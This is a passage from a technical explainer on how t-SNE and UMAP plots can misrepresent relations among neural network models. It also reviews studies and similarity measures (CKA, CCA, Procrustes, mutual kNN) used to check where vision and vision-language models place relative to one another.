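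Ignoring an added constant can even be an advantage, because noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance and hides the clusters. In one test, Bergam and colleagues drew samples from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the t-SNE plot still showed two clusters. This is useful if the differences are real and obscured by noise, but the plot doesn't show whether that is the case.

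### Nearly identical data can give different plots

The same cancellation also means that almost equidistant data sets can produce every layout t-SNE is capable of producing, since adding a large constant makes any data set look almost equidistant. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all exactly one unit apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different plots. They chose the changes deliberately, so the result shows what is possible, not how often it happens by accident. Networks with nearly equal pairwise correlations would be most at risk, because small measurement errors could decide their layout.

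A single extra point can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters merged, while a plot based on principal components hardly changed. In so many dimensions, the 400 points are all nearly the same distance apart, and the mean is closer to most of them than they are to each other. t-SNE therefore gives the added point a large share of their neighbour weight and places them all close to it. Bergam and colleagues also proved that, at the extreme setting of perplexity 1, adding a point can make a data set with a silhouette of 0.42 impossible to distinguish from one with no clusters.

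Something similar could happen on a plot of models if one network resembled an average of the others. If fifteen RDMs all correlate with each other at 0.36, their average correlates with each at 0.63, so a network with that average RDM would be the nearest neighbour of all fifteen. No study of vision and language models has shown such a hub, but the possibility is a good reason to redraw a plot with each network left out in turn.

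### Extreme outliers never appear as extreme

t-SNE is badly suited to showing that one network is unlike all the others, even though that would be an important finding. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). For large data sets, this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 in a t-SNE layout, even if it is a million in the original data. In their experiments, the ratio in the layout seldom exceeded 0.2.

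t-SNE can place outliers close to other points because of a step that van der Maaten and Hinton added to give outliers firm positions. However remote a point is, its weights on the other points still add up to 1, and t-SNE has to place it near some of them to reproduce those weights. In a sample of 5,050 credit-card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while principal component analysis mostly kept them apart.

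The gap around the language models on the 2021 plot is therefore a poor measure of how different they are from the other models. The plot might look the same whether they were somewhat further from the image networks than the vision-language models are, or much further.

### UMAP has most of the same problems

UMAP, which Huh and colleagues used, also builds a network of nearest neighbours, then lets connected points attract each other and the others repel. Attraction is stronger relative to repulsion than in standard t-SNE, and the clusters tend to be more compact. *The landscape of biomedical research* reports that, on a million PubMed articles, UMAP's layout resembled that of t-SNE with an exaggeration factor of 4. UMAP kept 2.8% of an article's nearest neighbours among its nearest on the page, compared with 12.5% for t-SNE without exaggeration.

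UMAP does not cancel an added constant exactly. On the blood cells and their impostor, Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP placed the clusters differently but still showed them as equally distinct. It was also unstable on nearly equidistant data and tended to place outliers inside clusters, whereas t-SNE more often left them at the edge. A single hub affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several hubs together still changed its clusters considerably. Switching to UMAP is therefore a weak check on a t-SNE plot.

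### Is t-SNE still useful for exploring data?

Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged that t-SNE can stop in different local minima. They argued that a local minimum of a cost function that captures what people want from a plot is often better than the best solution for one that doesn't, and they found little difference in quality between runs. Their results on digits support this argument. t-SNE separated the ten digits almost perfectly, while Sammon mapping, an older method, produced a ball in which only three digits stood somewhat apart. In a version of t-SNE that used all 60,000 images to place 6,000, guessing a digit from its nearest neighbour in the two-dimensional plot was wrong 5.13% of the time, compared with 5.75% when using the original 784 pixel values.

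Wattenberg and colleagues also defend t-SNE, as long as users learn how it behaves on simple examples and look at several plots. On this view, researchers can use t-SNE to find possible patterns, which they then test with other methods.

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Tara Chari and Lior Pachter reject using t-SNE and UMAP even for exploration. According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter found the methods unreliable for this purpose because they heavily distort gene-expression data and often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. Even if nobody treats a plot as proof, a pattern in it can influence which experiments people do next.

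t-SNE is easiest to justify when a data set is too large to inspect in any other way. Thousands of cells or digits have millions of pairwise distances, and a rough picture may be better than none. Fifteen models have only 105 distances, which a researcher can print in full, so there is much less reason to accept the distortion. The digits experiment also gives little support for using t-SNE at this scale.

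### How to check a plot of models

The most useful addition to such a plot is the table of similarities behind it, with the models ordered by group. The table shows that correlations of 0.68 and 0.05 are much further apart than correlations of 0.36 and 0.34, although t-SNE draws both cases identically. Averages within and between groups also help if the individual values are shown too, because one unusual network can shift the average of a group of three.

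Repeating the layout with different random starts reveals groups that depend on chance. *Current Projection Methods-Induced Biases at Subgroup Detection* reports eight t-SNE runs, identical except for the random seed, on points spread evenly over the surface of a ball. Some runs showed clearly separate groups, although the data had none. This check requires starting positions that differ between runs, but many programs now begin from a principal component plot. The documentation for openTSNE's *Preserving global structure* notes that the starting positions dictate the regions in which points end up, so ten runs may agree only because they share a start. scikit-learn can't use a principal component start with precomputed distances, so a plot made from them needs random positions or a start that the user supplies.

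The perplexity should also vary, perhaps from 2 to 10 for fifteen models. A group that appears at only one setting deserves little trust. If a group appears at every setting, that can rule out an accident of the algorithm, but the group may still be only weakly separated from the other models, because impostor datasets with weak clusters give the same layouts as strongly clustered data at every perplexity.

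Metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a better test of size because it tries to match the distances themselves. Its *stress* measures the mismatch that remains. If δᵢⱼ is the original distance and dᵢⱼ the distance on the page, one common version is

stress = √( Σ(δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σδᵢⱼ² )

A stress of 0 means that every distance on the page is correct. This is impossible even for four models that are all one unit apart. Their best layout is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, which has a stress of 0.17. The two diagonal pairs look considerably further apart than the other four pairs, although all six true distances are equal, and only the stress value indicates this distortion.

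For the clearly separated imaginary models, MDS would show three groups with wide gaps. For the barely separated ones, it would spread the points much more evenly, with high stress. A gap that appears under t-SNE but not under MDS is therefore suspect. However, MDS mainly fits the large distances, so it may misplace close neighbours, which t-SNE handles better. If both layouts show the same group and the stress is low, the group is probably not a product of either algorithm.

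A dendrogram arranges the models in a tree whose heights keep the scale of the distances. With average linkage, where the distance between two groups is the average over all pairs between them, the clearly separated families each form at a height of 0.32 and join at 0.95. The barely separated families, scaled to the correlations of 0.36 and 0.34, form at 0.64 and join at 0.66. The tight vision-only group of 2021 also appeared on a tree, so it doesn't depend on t-SNE. But hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any data, including noise, and different rules for joining groups can produce different trees.

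Resampling the probe items shows which branches are stable. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a researcher would draw 1,000 classes at random, allowing repeats, and rebuild every network's RDM from them. The researcher would leave out pairs made of the same class drawn twice, because their distance is zero in every network and would inflate the correlations. The next steps are to correlate the RDMs, build a new tree, and repeat the procedure many times, counting how often each group forms a complete branch. The researcher should resample classes rather than single distances, because distances that share a class are not independent and each class contributes to 999 of them. With so many classes, even correlations of 0.36 and 0.34 might give the same branches nearly every time, so the count should be reported with the heights at which the branches join.

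## What decides where a model lands when many models are compared?

The 2021 plot couldn't show whether its classifiers formed a group because they had learned without language or because nearly all of them had learned ImageNet's categories. Two later studies compared many more vision models, including self-supervised ones and the image encoders of CLIP-style networks. A model's position seems to depend on how capable it is in one study's plot, and on its *training objective*, the task it learned to perform, in the other's.

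### Capable models lie close together

Huh and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs from Places-365 through 78 vision models. For each photograph, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many each pair of models shared. The fraction shared, averaged over the photographs, is the pair's *mutual k-nearest-neighbour score*. It is 1 if the two lists always match and about 0.01 if they overlap only by chance.

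Huh and colleagues also tested every model on 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. Models that solved many tasks had higher similarity scores with each other than models that solved few tasks had with each other. On the UMAP plot, the capable models lie close together and the others are scattered.

Some of the scatter comes from the formula for distance, which is minus the logarithm of the score. Two models that share five of ten neighbours have a score of 0.5 and a distance of 0.69. Two that share half a neighbour on average have a score of 0.05 and a distance of 3.0, which is 4.3 times as far. If the distance were one minus the score, the second pair would be only 1.9 times as far apart as the first. The logarithm magnifies differences between the lowest scores most, so a drop from 0.02 to 0.01, or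 a tenth of a neighbour per photograph, adds as much distance as a drop from 1 to 0.5.

It's hard to tell how much this stretching affects the plot, because a logarithm doesn't change which models are a given model's nearest neighbours, and UMAP rescales the distances around each point. The empty space between the weak models therefore doesn't measure how much they differ. The comparison of average scores is better evidence, since it uses neither the logarithm nor UMAP.

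The choice of models also affects what the plot can show. Only 17 of the 78 models are vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. They include classifiers, MAE, DINO and CLIP models. The other 61 are ResNets. One has random weights, and 60 were trained contrastively on images alone. Of these 60, 47 are ResNet-18s each trained on a different set of realistic or synthetic images, and nine are ResNet-50s trained on nine synthetic sets.

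Most of the models therefore differ in what images they learned from. The strong models probably include most of the large transformers, which learned from large collections of photographs, while many of the weak ones learned from images that look little like photographs. Each weak network could well be weak in its own way because of its unusual training images, even if competence doesn't generally make models more alike. The plot is consistent with convergence, but it can't separate the effect of competence from the effects of size, architecture and training images. It also provides little evidence about whether learning from text gives a model a distinctive position, because CLIP makes up only part of a group of 17.

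### Image-text models form a group of their own

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, chose their models with such differences in mind. Their 64 vision models consist of 30 supervised models (mostly ordinary classifiers), 20 self-supervised models and the image encoders of 14 image-text models that, like CLIP, learned to match images with texts. They measured similarity with linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two models' tables of inner products on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most.

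Ciernik and colleagues calculated the CKA of all 2,016 pairs among 64 models on each of 23 image datasets. They used at most 10,000 images per dataset, after checking on ImageNet that more images hardly changed the scores. They then drew t-SNE plots for three of the datasets: a collection of flower photographs, ImageNet-1k, and PatchCamelyon, which consists of microscope images of tissue.

On all three plots, the image-text models and most of the self-supervised models formed distinct clusters. Colouring the same points by architecture (convolutional network or transformer) or number of parameters revealed no obvious groups. The study's heat map of all the scores showed the highest similarities among image-text models. Their grouping therefore doesn't depend on t-SNE, although their apparent separation from the other models might.

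This partly answers the question left over from 2021. Sixteen of the 20 self-supervised models learned from ImageNet-1k, and nine of those are ResNet-50s, the kind of network that the earlier study lacked. Only four learned from other images, so the clusters that most of the self-supervised models formed must include networks trained on the same photographs as the classifiers. Training on the same photographs without language was therefore not enough to group a model with the classifiers. This suggests that labels were part of the reason the 2021 "vision-only" models grouped together, though the two studies used different similarity measures.

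The two studies disagree about which models are most alike. In the 2021 study, the vision-only networks formed a compact group and the vision-language models lay further out. In this one, the image-text models are the most similar to one another, and the similarities among supervised models vary widely across datasets.

The choice of models is a likely reason the two plots differ. Devillers and colleagues' four vision-language models varied widely in training task and training-set size, while their supervised models were all variants of ResNet-50. Ciernik and colleagues' image-text models all learned by matching images with text, and 12 of the 14 were vision transformers. Their supervised models included VGG, EfficientNet, Swin and several other designs. Devillers and colleagues also compared class averages instead of individual pictures. How tight a group looks depends heavily on which models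 the researchers picked, so neither plot shows that vision-language models in general are more or less uniform than classifiers.

### Do the relations between models carry over to other images?

Two networks may represent photographs of dogs similarly but satellite images differently. To measure how much the similarity between models depends on the images, Ciernik and colleagues computed the CKA score of every pair of models on each of two datasets, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. They call this correlation *similarity consistency*.

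Suppose there are three models, X, Y and Z. On photographs of animals, the pairs X–Y, X–Z and Y–Z score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. On satellite images they score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Every score has changed, but the pairs have kept their order and relative spacing, so the consistency is 1. If the scores on satellite images were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the consistency would be −0.5. The measure shows whether the pairs that are more similar on one dataset are also more similar on the other, not whether two models are equally similar on both.

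Across the 253 possible pairs of the 23 datasets, the average consistency for the 64 models was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. A correlation of 0.756 means that the scores on one dataset account for about 57% of the variation in the scores on another. The average would probably be lower for unrelated datasets, because three of the 23 are subsets of ImageNet.

Ciernik and colleagues then repeated the calculation for pairs of models with particular training objectives:

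| Pairs of models | How well their relations carried over |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised with self-supervised | Best of all |
| Self-supervised with image-text or supervised | Better than average |
| Supervised with supervised | Least reliably of the three same-objective groups |
| Image-text with supervised | Worst of all |

The ranking of image-text and supervised models depends on the similarity measure. With a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours, pairs of supervised models were more consistent than pairs of image-text models.

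Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised and image-text models learn features tied to the categories in their training data, which generalise poorly to images without those categories. Self-supervised models don't have to learn explicit categories, so their features may suit a wider range of images. They also offer two other explanations. The vectors for self-supervised models usually came from a layer that may be further from the training task, and the self-supervised tasks varied widely, from solving jigsaw puzzles made of image pieces to reconstructing missing patches.

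The variety matters because a correlation depends on how much the scores differ across pairs of models. Suppose each pair has a typical CKA score, and each dataset moves it up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, the expected consistency is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8. If their standard deviation is only 0.05, the expected consistency falls to 0.2, even though changing the dataset moves each score just as much.

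A varied group of models can therefore look more consistent than a uniform one for purely statistical reasons. This could partly explain why self-supervised models look more consistent than image-text models, whose similarity scores with each other are generally high. It is a less convincing explanation for the supervised models, because their scores vary a lot between datasets. They were very similar to each other on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet-1k.

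### Is the training objective really the cause?

The title of the study states that the objective "drives" consistency, and it is tempting to say the same about the clusters on the plots. But the three kinds of model also learned from different data:

| Training objective | ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | 142 to 700 million images | Billions of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 30 | 0 | 0 |
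| Self-supervised | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Image-text | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Every model with more than a billion training images was an image-text model, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised. No image-text model was trained on either version of ImageNet. A cluster of image-text models on the plot is therefore also a cluster of models trained on huge web collections. Several of them shared training images, since three were trained on LAION2B, three more on a collection that contains it, and three others on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs.

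Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but conclude that the amount of data matters less than the objective. They point out that relations between ImageNet-21k models and models trained on the larger collections carried over poorly, while ImageNet-1k models, which had more varied objectives, didn't show the same pattern. Their conclusion is reasonable when comparing supervised and self-supervised models, since both kinds learned from ImageNet-1k. The argument helps much less with image-text models, because no other kind of model learned from the same images.

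Their second check uses six models as fixed reference points, which they call anchors:

| | Supervised | Self-supervised | Image-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | SimCLR | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
| Large vision transformer | ViT-L | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-L |

For each anchor, they measured how consistent its similarities to models of each kind were. Similarities to self-supervised models were the most consistent for every anchor. Even the supervised and image-text anchors had more consistent similarities to self-supervised models than to models of their own kind, at least with linear CKA. The pattern was much the same in both rows of the table, so architecture and size probably don't explain it.

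The anchors don't remove the difference in training data, though. SimCLR and the supervised ResNet-50 both learned from ImageNet-1k, but the OpenCLIP ResNet-50 learned from 400 million image-text pairs. They also don't remove the statistical effect of variety, because each anchor is still compared with the same varied group of self-supervised models.

A third check shows that the content of the training images does matter. Ciernik and colleagues compared classifiers of four convolutional designs, with one version of each trained on ImageNet-1k and another on the scenes of Places-365. Similarities among the networks trained on scenes were more consistent across datasets than similarities among those trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that a narrower training set leaves networks fewer ways to differ. However, each group has only four networks, so each correlation within a group is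 based on only six pairs.

The evidence that labels affect a model's position is fairly good, because the study includes models trained with and without labels on the same photographs. The study does not establish whether the image-text models differ from the others because of the captions, the kind of images or the number of images they were trained on.

### Training networks on the same images

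Researchers can separate these causes by training their own networks instead of collecting finished ones. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks, controlling how much their data and tasks overlapped. In one series, two image classifiers learned the same classes but shared anywhere from none to all of their training images. In another, the number of shared classes varied, but this also changed the number of shared images.

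To vary the task alone, Li, Vu and colleagues built a dataset of 800,000 simple pictures of coloured shapes and digits. Both networks in a pair saw the same pictures, but how much their labels overlapped varied. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. For example, one learned shape and digit while the other learned shape and colour. At the highest level, both learned all three attributes.

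Across all the experiments, which also included small language models, models that shared more data or more tasks had more similar representations, and sharing both had the strongest effect. A later version of the study, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, extends the experiments to large language models and reports the association in many settings, but not all.

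This supports the claim that objectives affect representations. Training data also had an effect, which makes the difference in training data harder to dismiss. In the test with identical pictures, more overlap also meant more detailed labels, with the number of classes rising from eight or ten at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. Two networks that must tell 800 combinations apart may become more alike partly because the task is more demanding, not only because it is the same task.

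None of these networks learned from captions. To study the effect of captions, it helps to compare CLIP with the image-only method most like it, which *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) identifies as SimCLR. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and learns to match them while telling them apart from the other photographs in the batch. CLIP does the same with a photograph and its caption. In principle, a researcher can therefore keep the images, the encoder and most of the objective, and change only what each photograph is matched with.

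Even then the match isn't perfect, because SimCLR usually gets newly altered copies of a photograph on each pass through the data, whereas CLIP usually gets the same caption again. Matching them fully would require a new caption for each photograph on every pass.

### The SLIP family

*SLIP* (2021) combines SimCLR and CLIP. One image encoder learns both to match photographs with their captions and to match altered copies of the same photograph. The three models are convenient to compare because SimCLR has only the image task, CLIP has only the caption task, and SLIP has both.

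Conwell, Graham and colleagues (*The perceptual primacy of feeling*, 2025) used the family in a study of how well 180 vision networks predict people's feelings about photographs. The family comes in three sizes of vision transformer, all trained on the same 15 million images. For each network, the researchers fitted a linear model from its activations to people's average ratings, then tested it on photographs left out of the fitting. Training with language improved the predictions when the images and architecture were held fixed.

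*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) shows that adding captions to the image task improved predictions of beauty ratings, but replacing the image task with captions made no clear difference. The predictive accuracy of SLIP, which is trained on both tasks, was 0.067 higher than that of SimCLR, which is trained on the image task alone (95% interval 0.037 to 0.096). CLIP, which is trained on captions instead of the image task, scored 0.010 higher than SimCLR, with an interval of −0.027 to 0.041, so it may be no more accurate.

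These results concern how well networks predict ratings, and they may not carry over to plots of models, which are based on similarity. A linear model can give a large weight to a direction that contributes almost nothing to the distances between images. Networks with nearly the same RDM could therefore predict ratings with different accuracy, and those with quite different RDMs could predict them equally well. Conwell and colleagues found, for example, that ImageNet classifiers predicted ratings no better than self-supervised models did, even though the two kinds form different groups on Ciernik and colleagues' plots. If the results did carry over, "trained with text" would be too coarse a label, since CLIP and SLIP both learned from text.

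### CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at the vectors more directly. They trained CLIP and DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, from scratch with the same vision transformer and 20 passes through the same ten million images, but gave the captions only to CLIP.

A linear classifier trained on each model's vectors reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. On finer distinctions, CLIP was far better at identifying car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), while DINO was slightly better at identifying flowers (80.7% against 78.7%).

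Liu and colleagues then searched the training images for pairs with a high cosine similarity in one model (above 0.8) and a low one in the other (below 0.5). Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same written text, while pairs that were close only in DINO tended to share colours or visual style. Because the search selected extreme disagreements, it shows what the disagreements are about but not how common they are.

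They also measured average cosines on two small sets of images:

| Images | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Different letters and digits | 0.713 | 0.877 |
| Different visual patterns, such as grids and dots | 0.497 | 0.478 |

CLIP separates the letters and digits more clearly than DINO, which fits CLIP's sensitivity to text. The difference for patterns is tiny and in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues take the two results together as support for their account, but cosines from different models aren't on a common scale. If DINO's cosines were more spread out than CLIP's, they could be higher for similar-looking images and lower for varied ones without any difference in how the two models order the images. An RDM correlation or a CKA score between the two encoders would have been more informative.

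Still, this is the best evidence here that captions can change how a network arranges images when the images and architecture stay the same. The captions may not account for all of the change, because DINO's objective, unlike CLIP's, doesn't contrast true pairs with mismatched ones. Ten million images is also a small training set by CLIP's standards, and Liu and colleagues name larger sets as the next step.

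Models trained with different objectives can also have a great deal in common, which a t-SNE plot of the models would hide. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a set that the networks shared when representing natural images. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain scans.

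### How far a plot from one dataset generalises

In Ciernik and colleagues' results, the ranking of model pairs by similarity is largely consistent across datasets, but the similarity scores rarely transfer. Two models with a CKA of 0.6 on one dataset may have a quite different score on another and still be more similar than most other pairs.

Pairs of models with a very high or very low average similarity score varied little across the datasets, while those in the middle varied most. Some of this is inevitable because scores can't exceed 1, so a pair averaging 0.95 has little room to rise. But the pattern remained when Ciernik and colleagues stretched the top of the scale with two transformations. So two networks that are almost identical on one dataset are likely to be close on another. It is much less certain whether a network is slightly nearer to one group than to another.

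The choice of datasets also matters. Relations carried over well between collections of varied everyday objects, and especially well between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small images. They carried over poorly between almost any dataset and photographs of aircraft, retinal scans or PatchCamelyon's tissue images. The relations found on ImageNet-1k, the usual choice for such comparisons, differed somewhat from those found on other datasets, particularly the two CIFAR collections.

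Huh and colleagues' plot used only Places-365, so it doesn't show whether the same models would gather in the centre for medical or satellite images. The clusters in Ciernik and colleagues' plots have better support because they appeared for objects, flowers and tissue. This is evidence that the groups persist across different kinds of images, but the distances between them may still change.

The 2021 plot is less reliable. Its main finding concerned the distance between vision-language models and classifiers, but in the larger study, relations between image-text and supervised models carried over least well from one set of images to another. These relations were also less consistent on natural images than on specialised ones. The 2021 study measured the distance only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so CLIP's position relative to individual classifiers could easily change with a different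 set of photographs.

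## Which similarity measures can check a placement, and why do they disagree?

Devillers and colleagues correlated RDMs, Huh and colleagues counted shared neighbours, and Ciernik and colleagues used linear CKA. Their plots could therefore differ because of the measure as well as the models. Repeating a comparison with another measure is a useful check only if that measure responds to differences that the original leaves out.

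### The formulas

In the formulas below, X and Y are the tables of vectors that two networks produce for the same n items. Each row is an item and each column is a unit, with the column's mean subtracted. The two tables can have different numbers of columns.

RSA correlates the two networks' distances over all pairs of items, and the choice of distance determines which changes to a network affect the score. With Euclidean distance, rotation and uniform scaling make no difference, as in the cat-and-truck example. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, also doesn't depend on the length of each vector. Correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. That mean depends on the axes, so most rotations change the distances, and two networks that differ only by a rotation can score below 1.

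The correlation coefficient removes more information. Spearman's keeps only the order of the distances, and even Pearson's doesn't measure how strong a pattern is. Suppose two networks divide fifteen items into the same three families, which are clearly separated in one network and barely separated in the other, as in the t-SNE example. RSA gives a perfect 1, while linear CKA gives 0.55.

Linear CKA compares inner products instead of distances:

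CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Like RSA with Euclidean distance, linear CKA doesn't change under rotation or uniform scaling. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formula in terms of principal directions, the perpendicular directions that PCA finds:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

λᵢ is the variance along direction i of X, μⱼ is the variance along direction j of Y, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the items' positions along the two. If one shared direction has ten times the variance of another in both networks, it counts a hundred times as much.

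A variant called RBF CKA replaces each inner product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the Euclidean distance between two items. The bandwidth σ is usually a fraction of the median distance. A small σ gives nearly all the weight to close pairs, so the score reflects local structure. If σ is far too small, every item resembles only itself, and the score approaches 1 for any two networks.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as highly as possible across the items. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The result is a list of correlations ρ₁ to ρₚ, where p is the smaller number of units, and researchers usually report their mean or the mean of their squares. The mean square is

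CCA = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ² / p

which is the numerator of CKA without the variances. A direction that hardly varies counts as much as the dominant one. CCA therefore doesn't change under any invertible linear map, meaning any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that can be undone.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are items. Two ResNet-50s with 2,048 units each would get a perfect CCA score on the 1,000 ImageNet class averages, whatever they had learned. CCA therefore can't check the 2021 plot on the plot's own probe set.

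Two variants reduce the influence of small directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only enough principal directions to explain a chosen share of the variance, often 99%, before applying CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted average of the ρ's. Published formulas for the weights differ, so two papers that report PWCCA may not have calculated the same thing. Kornblith and colleagues base each weight on inner products with the network's units, whereas *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses the size of the canonical variable.

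Procrustes analysis, which Li and colleagues used to map image vectors onto word vectors, also provides a similarity measure, namely the distance that remains between X and Y after the best rotation or reflection. If both tables are first scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, the squared distance is

d² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a table's singular values. The quantity ‖XᵀY‖∗ is then a similarity between 0 and 1. Large directions still count for more, but less so than in CKA. A shared direction with ten times the variance of another in both networks counts ten times as much, not a hundred.

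In 2021, Williams and colleagues proposed a family of *shape metrics* that builds on Procrustes analysis. One member is the angle whose cosine is the Procrustes similarity. Another is stricter because it allows only reordering of the units, not rotation.

Unlike many distances made from similarity scores, the angle obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C can't be more than the distances from A to B and from B to C added together. Suppose A and B score 0.71, B and C also score 0.71, and A and C score 0. If the distance is one minus the score, the first two distances add up to only about 0.6, but the distance from A to C is 1. No three points on a page can have those distances. If the scores are cosines, the corresponding angles are about 45, 45 and 90 degrees, and three points can have those distances. CKA scores can also be converted to angles, because CKA is the cosine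 of the angle between two tables of inner products.

Mutual kNN leaves out distances altogether:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

Nₓ(i) and Nᵧ(i) are the sets of item i's k nearest neighbours in the two networks. The score stays the same as long as these sets do, even if whole clusters move. For example, two models could both group animals and plants separately, but one could place the animals at the opposite end of the space from where the other places them. The score could still be 1 if every cluster has more than k members.

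### One pair of models, five scores

Suppose two networks share one direction, perhaps a scale from natural to artificial, along which the items have a variance of 100. Each network also has 50 directions of its own, each with a variance of 1 and unrelated to those of the other network. The items' positions along every direction follow a bell curve.

For linear CKA, the shared direction contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the numerator and the private directions contribute nothing. The denominator is 100² + 50 × 1² = 10,050, so the score is 0.995. The other measures give very different results:

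| Measure | Unchanged by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.995 |
| RSA (Pearson, squared Euclidean distance) | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.995 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.67 |
| Mutual kNN (1,000 items, k = 10) | Anything that keeps each item's neighbours | About 0.08 |
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 0.02 |

Except for mutual kNN, these are the values for an unlimited number of items. With few items and many units, chance can raise some of the scores considerably.

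RSA matches CKA because the largest differences in distance all come from the shared direction. The Procrustes similarity is the shared direction's share of the total variance, 100/150. CCA gives one perfect correlation and fifty of zero, so the mean is 1/51, or about 0.02. SVCCA also gives about 0.02 if it keeps 99% of the variance, but it gives 1 if it keeps only 60%, because only the shared direction is then left.

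The neighbour score is low because many items lie close together along the shared direction. An item near the middle has about 235 others within 3 units of it along that direction, which adds at most 9 to the squared distance. The private directions add 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so they largely determine which of these items are the ten nearest. The private directions of the two networks are unrelated, so the two lists of nearest neighbours share less than one item on average. That is still more than the 0.1 expected by chance, because the neighbours in both networks come from the same part of the shared direction.

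If the networks instead share the 50 small directions and differ in the large one, linear CKA falls to 0.005 and mean CCA rises to 0.98. Both scores are correct, but they measure different kinds of agreement. A linear CKA of 0.995 shows that the networks agree on the main division among the items, but it is almost no evidence of whether they agree on finer distinctions.

### Tests with networks whose relation is known

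To choose between measures, researchers have built cases in which they know, or think they know, which representations ought to be similar.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on small photographs, changing only the random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. A good measure should pick the layer in the same position.

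| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, better of two versions | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, better of two versions | 10.6% |

This strong result for CKA doesn't hold everywhere. On transformers trained to translate text, all the measures did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the best. Measures also score higher on this test if they ignore differences between networks trained from different random starting weights, and those differences may sometimes matter.

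In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to changes that don't. They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, and found that CKA and PWCCA had opposite weaknesses.

PWCCA was too sensitive to random initialization. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

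CKA was not sensitive enough to lost information. Ding and colleagues deleted principal directions from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a linear classifier on what remained to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between models trained from different random starts. CKA passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance passed it at about 85% deleted, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55% deleted, with accuracy at 75%.

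Ding and colleagues then made the test quantitative. In each of several collections of networks, they took the most accurate representation as a reference and checked whether those further from it also differed more in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for some of these tests, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
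| BERT: layer and random start | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
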